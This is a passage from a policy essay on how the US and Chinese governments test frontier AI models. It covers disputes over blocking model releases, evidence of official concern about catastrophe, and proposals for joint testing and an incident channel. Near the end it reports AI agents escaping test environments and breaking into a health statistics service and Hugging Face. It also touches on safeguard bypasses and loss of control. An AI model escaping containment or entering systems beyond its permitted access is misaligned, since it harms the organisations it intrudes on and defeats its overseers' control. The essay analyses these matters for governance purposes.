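None of these proposals seems close to becoming law. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reported on 30 November that AI legislation had largely stalled. Democrats will take control of both chambers in January, and their leaders want a bill, but the White House may resist. Any bill not passed before the current Congress ends will have to be reintroduced.

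### Objections to a power to block

Sacks has accused Anthropic of trying to capture its regulator by spreading fear. The worry is that a large developer will help write rules that it can afford to follow but smaller rivals can't. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports a chilly reception for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic. Lorica (2026), who is sceptical of new regulation, asks in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model is safe enough.

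These are good reasons to have public testers and published criteria, and to be wary of auditors whom developers choose and pay, but they are weaker reasons to keep the present system, in which companies already have a great deal of influence. Amazon, which develops its own models, set off the withdrawal of Anthropic's models with a few phone calls. The government also has no published criteria for deciding which "trusted partners" get a powerful model early. The Federation of American Scientists wants NIST to publish criteria based on what an organisation does.

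Others object that a power to block would slow innovation and help China. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that anything that holds back the technology would leave the United States behind, and that criminals would ignore the rules. In Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026), Jim Reid of Deutsche Bank warns that lasting restrictions would be bad for American technology companies. Anthropic argued that demanding perfect resistance to bypasses would stop nearly all new releases, because no developer knows how to achieve it.

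The delays in June and July were short, lasting less than three weeks for Fable and 13 days for GPT-5.6. The uncertainty probably did more damage, since Anthropic had no warning and did not know what would satisfy the government. A fixed testing period with known criteria would let companies plan, but the criteria would have to allow for imperfect safeguards. Anthropic proposes to judge a bypass by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days would disrupt companies much more than the summer delays did, so it needs a stronger justification than a routine test does.

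The danger of political misuse is the hardest to answer because the Anthropic case shows signs of it. Fortune (2026) cites an unnamed source who suggested that the company had angered officials by consulting Moussouris, whom the administration saw as a "radical Democrat". Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the controls as proof that the Pentagon had been right to drop Anthropic. *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser, could not tell whether the motive was hostility to the company or extreme caution about security.

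Sacks denied any connection with the Pentagon dispute. The request to OpenAI two weeks later partly supports him, because it shows that officials also worried about other companies' models. But Anthropic received an order backed by criminal penalties, not a request. Sacks said this was because Anthropic had refused to cooperate. Outsiders cannot judge whether the government treated the two companies equally without seeing the evidence on both models.

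Anthropic itself supports a government power to block unsafe releases if a statute makes the process transparent, fair and based on technical facts. Requiring court approval would protect companies better than the June letter did, but a court may be too slow when a model is about to be released. As a compromise, officials could impose a short hold based on a documented test, but would need a judge's approval to extend it.

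A statute could also protect testers' access to information by requiring companies to provide it. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress warned after the June order that such actions could discourage companies from being open with the government. Under voluntary agreements, a company that fears punishment for a bad result can share less information or delay sharing it.

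## Does testing capacity show that a government fears catastrophe, and is it enough for joint work?

A government's testing capacity might seem a good measure of how much it fears catastrophe, because hiring testers, funding them and giving them legal powers takes more commitment than making speeches. A government that expects AI to help terrorists make pathogens, or to escape its operators' control, should want early warning, and for that it has to pay specialists and obtain access to models. If it has done neither, perhaps it doesn't take the danger seriously.

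A fact is evidence that a government fears catastrophe only to the extent that the fact is more likely to be true of a worried government than of an unworried one. Suppose, hypothetically, that 90% of worried governments would test models for hacking ability, but so would 70% of unworried ones, because every government has networks to defend. If we initially put the chance that a government is worried at 50%, learning that it runs these tests raises that chance only to 56% (0.9 ÷ 1.6).

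Suppose 30% of worried governments would run laboratory trials of whether a model helps novices make pathogens, but only 3% of unworried ones would. If we initially think a government is 50% likely to be worried, learning that it runs these trials raises that probability to 91%. If it doesn't run them, the probability falls only to 42%, because most worried governments don't run them either. Tests with few other uses are therefore the best evidence of concern, but the lack of such a test is only weak evidence that a government is unconcerned.

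### Other reasons to test, or not to

The American budget request for 2027 is a fairly costly signal of concern, because it would raise the US centre's funding to $27 million while cutting NIST's total by more than half. In China, the gap between official statements and spending is wider. President Xi Jinping has called for AI to stay under human control, but CnAISDA, which represents China on the subject abroad, had no budget or staff of its own in 2025.

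Both countries also have facts that complicate the inference:

| Complication | American fact | Chinese fact |
|---|---|---|
| Testing helps a country compete | All five model evaluations that the centre has published since 2025 are about Chinese models | CAICT tests models for a ministry that promotes the AI industry |
| Testing serves political control of content | The centre measured how often Chinese models repeat party narratives | Political and social content accounts for 75% of the questions that the filing standard requires |
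| Testing serves cyber defence | The threshold for covered frontier models depends only on hacking ability | The Ministry of State Security takes part in testing related to software flaws |
| Testing serves diplomacy | The centre has to help secure American dominance of international standards | Experts pressed for a safety institute after hearing that China needed one to be invited abroad |
| A worried government may lack talent | The centre hires only citizens and cannot match company pay | Content graders cannot judge whether a laboratory protocol would work |
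| A worried government may test in secret | The NSA's benchmarks and results are classified | Outsiders cannot see the security ministry's tests |
| A capable institute may outlast political interest | The centre kept its core testing work after President Trump revoked the order that led to it | Shanghai AI Laboratory tests for frontier risks, but no regulator is known to have to act on the results |

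No known public order in either country requires tests of whether domestic models might escape human control. A shortage of talent explains this less well than it explains a small testing team, because a government with few biologists can still order an agency to start recruiting them.

The subjects a government leaves out of its existing tests may reveal more about its priorities than its budget does. Trump's June order on hacking set no threshold for biology, and the CAC's filing test requires no questions about pathogens. These omissions suggest that both governments have other priorities, though they don't prove indifference to biological risk. The US centre covers biology separately, and Chinese officials may be waiting for the technical standards that TC260 is writing.

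### How worried is Beijing about losing control?

The case that China's government is worried rests mainly on the government's own documents. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters account from September, traces how these documents have changed. TC260's 2024 framework described AI competing with humans for control, and the 2025 version added that this might follow a sudden leap in intelligence. An expert commentary on the CAC's website later explained that the framework's new principle of preventing loss of control was meant to guard against threats to human survival.

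Rules for companies take more commitment than documents like these, which are easy to issue. In May 2026 the CAC and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. According to The Straits Times, developers must get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour by agents and at recovering from it. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" as a security risk and give users the final say over an agent's decisions. Such demands are hard to explain as diplomacy because they fall on Chinese developers. However, ordinary product safety could explain many of them, since no customer wants an agent that wipes a database. The newspaper's account also mentions no test that an agent has to pass.

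Singer and colleagues consider CnAISDA's experts sincere. In June 2025, they proposed an early check on the group's influence within China: whether that July's conference in Shanghai would lead to concrete commitments. The conference led to a reissue of older company promises. AI Frontiers concluded afterwards that CnAISDA had taken little substantive action on global-scale risks, and that China still gave frontier safety lower priority than development. It said that domestic work by CnAISDA, such as testing, would be stronger evidence of official concern, but a year later the association was still holding workshops.

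Others see China's interest in AI safety mainly as diplomacy. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* argues that China treated the first official AI talks, in 2024, as a way to steady its whole relationship with Washington, much as it had treated climate talks. In September 2026, a foreign ministry spokesman similarly called the new AI dialogue an inherent element of stable relations and added that the United Nations should remain the main channel for governing AI, according to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026).

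These readings are compatible. Advisers can be frightened while the ministries that fund them care more about a seat at international meetings. Officials may also hold a view between fear and indifference. According to a 2026 CNA article, Chinese policymakers largely see AI as powerful but governable. Officials who think so would write principles and rules for developers, as they have done, and might see less need for specialists who measure how dangerous a model is. That seems the best explanation of why China has detailed texts on loss of control but no compulsory test for it.

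### What worries Washington?

Fear of hackers and rivals explains American policy better than fear of losing control of AI does. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the White House completed its voluntary testing framework in August, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. Those breaches were failures of control, but the framework measures hacking ability. This is relevant to loss of control because an agent needs some hacking skill to break out of a secure system, but a hacking score doesn't show whether the agent is disposed to try.

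Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that American developers had to keep their technological lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In September, Trump had said he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve that lead.

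However, NIST's draft guide to uplift studies has few uses apart from finding out whether AI helps people do dangerous things. By the reasoning above, it is fairly good evidence that someone in the government is worried about weapons, though it is only a draft from one agency. The guidance on loss-of-control incidents from NIST, the NSA and CISA is evidence of the same kind. But the government is a collection of offices with different fears, and those that worry about biology and loss of control have less power than those that worry about hacking.

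Officials in each country are most specific about risks from the other country's models. In a September article, China's security minister named Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as serious risks to China's critical infrastructure. Both governments would therefore have a motive to test foreign models even if neither had ever considered human extinction.

Whether a government sincerely fears catastrophe matters less for joint work than it might seem. Two governments can compare tests because they share an interest in the result, as long as each can check the other's figures.

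### What the two governments have agreed

The first official AI talks between the United States and China, held in Geneva in May 2024, had modest results, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025). Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* describes a mismatch between the technical experts sent by the United States and the political and foreign policy officials sent by China. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society wrote in mid-2026 that this was still the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of administration in Washington.

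At their Beijing summit in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to restart talks, according to *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (Zhu, 2026). The first round took place in September as part of trade consultations. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the leaders set up a standing dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents at a Washington summit later that month, but that the summit produced no other major breakthroughs.

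Testing entered the public agenda on 10 November, when Bessent said in a speech in New York that he expected the two sides to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that China's public summary of the September agreement did not mention this.

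Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more coordination against AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control. Bessent reported an agreement that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Neither account mentions testing. Another exchange was due by the end of November under the September agreement, and no known public report describes a separate meeting of experts that month.

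### Who would be the counterpart?

Bessent was due to lead the American side of the talks in September, according to Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, which cites Reuters. The subject would not be new to him, because the Treasury helped build the classified hacking tests, but it has no known team of model testers. The US centre is the obvious body to send because its work is unclassified and it has already run joint tests with Britain. Its staff would first need to know whether the White House or the Commerce Department was instructing them.

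China would have more trouble choosing whom to send, because its best testers have no authority over developers, while the CAC has that authority but has concentrated on content. A useful delegation would include both a tester from Shanghai AI Laboratory or CAICT and an official from the CAC. Sending both would also avoid the mismatch of 2024, and CnAISDA could perhaps make the introductions.

The US centre's duty to assess adversaries' models could discourage Chinese testers, since anything they told it might end up in an intelligence report. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports that some former American officials value the talks partly because they give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the centre's parent department also tightened controls on advanced chips, including those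 that Chinese organisations rent through data centres abroad.

### The network that China has not joined

Government testers can already compare methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, founded in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In July 2026 it met in Seoul alongside a machine-learning conference. Members demonstrated testing tools and discussed the difficulties of evaluating agents, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

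Members have also organised joint testing exercises, and DigiChina noted in early 2025 that China's part in them was uncertain. It collected several explanations for China's absence from the founding. Beijing may have been slow to create an institute, the organisers may have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials may have feared announcing an institute and then not being invited. China has had a body that could represent it since February 2025, so a delay in creating one no longer explains its absence.

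Membership would give Chinese testers contact with their foreign counterparts and perhaps a role in joint exercises. Even without membership, they can use the network's first public guide to best practice and Britain's Inspect software, which Shanghai AI Laboratory has already used.

The US centre's mandate to pursue American dominance of standards is one obstacle to Chinese membership of the network. CnAISDA has meanwhile brought foreigners to its own events. At its July workshop, participants discussed the mutual recognition of standards, and Andrew Yao told them that trust would come from "open methodologies, shared standards, and reproducible evaluations", according to the Institute for AI International Governance. Mutual recognition would require much more than shared methods, because each government would have to accept the other's evaluation of a model without repeating the test, which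 neither is likely to do soon.

### Four tasks, from least to most secret

Brookings fellow Kyle Chan suggests starting with limited exchanges of non-sensitive technical information, according to EconoTimes. The tasks below are ordered by how much each side would have to reveal.

| Task | What it would expose | Likely participants |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on a shared vocabulary | Almost nothing | Diplomats and standards experts |
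| Share test methods | How skilled each side's testers are | US centre, Shanghai AI Laboratory, CAICT |
| Test one open-weight model in parallel | Skill at elicitation, and any dangerous result | The same testers |
| Exchange dangerous findings | Flaws in models and networks, and how each side found them | Regulators, security agencies and developers |

Before the September round, Paul Triolo expected the two sides to try to agree on basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model. They don't yet use the same name for the technology. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts of the September agreement, where the White House calls the new forum a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and Beijing calls it an "AI Dialogue". A definition of "frontier model" would be harder to agree on, because the American threshold is secret and covers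 only hacking, while China's filing rules select services by their audience. The negotiators could leave both systems unchanged and adopt a separate public definition based on scores in a few named tests.

Methods are the next easiest thing to share. Testers could compare how many attempts they allow, how they detect cheating and how they report uncertainty, without revealing any of their questions about weapons. The Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, called in October for the two countries to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). Bessent's "best practices" could be part of that discussion. Some methods should stay private because they would also help an attacker, such as advice on removing a model's refusals.

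Testing the same open-weight model in parallel would show whether the two sides' results can be trusted. Each team would download identical files and run the same tasks on its own machines, with the same tools and number of attempts. The teams would then exchange scores and run records. Cybench would be a good first choice because it is public and both the US centre and Shanghai AI Laboratory already use it. The teams could test one Chinese model and one American model, such as GLM-5.2 and OpenAI's gpt-oss, so that the exercise does not single out one country's industry.

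The teams would need to attempt each task enough times to tell a real disagreement from luck. In the worst case, where the model has an even chance on every task, two equally good teams that attempted each of Cybench's 40 tasks once could differ by up to about 22 percentage points by chance. (The standard error of the difference is √(2 × 0.25 ÷ 40), or about 11 points, and the 95% range is roughly twice that.) With ten attempts per task, the range shrinks to about seven points. If the gap were still 15 points, one team would be drawing out the model's abilities better than the other, and the records might show how.

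Both countries have enough skilled people for such a trial, which might occupy a few engineers on each side for a month. It would reveal no model secrets, but the better team would give away something about its skill, and either government might refuse for that reason. The two sides could reveal less by agreeing on one simple set-up and leaving out their best techniques. The scores would then be a weaker measure of the model's full ability, but the teams could still check whether they measure the same thing in the same way.

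Exchanging dangerous findings would do the most good but is the hardest to arrange. If American testers found a way past the safeguards on Mythos, telling Beijing would give China's security ministry a hacking tool. Sharing makes more sense for open-weight models, because attackers can look for the same weaknesses and no developer can fix every copy. It also makes more sense for biology than for hacking. As Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy argues, neither country benefits if small groups can obtain biological capabilities that once required a state laboratory. A warning could name the model and the kind of danger without including the prompts the testers used.

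The incident channel could carry such warnings, but the governments have not said publicly who will staff it, what counts as an incident or what the other side should do after an alert. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Christopher LaRoche warns that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical accident for an attack. Recent accidents make this plausible. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service during an internal exercise, and in July escaped OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August Moonshot's Kimi K3 escaped from a British test environment. If an American AI agent had entered a Chinese hospital network, Beijing would have had to work out quickly whether the NSA had sent it.

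Testers could help prevent that mistake. They know what an agent's activity looks like when the agent strays from its task, and they could agree in advance on the records a developer should keep and hand over after an escape. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. They could use that meeting to name the people who will staff the channel and the testers who will advise them.
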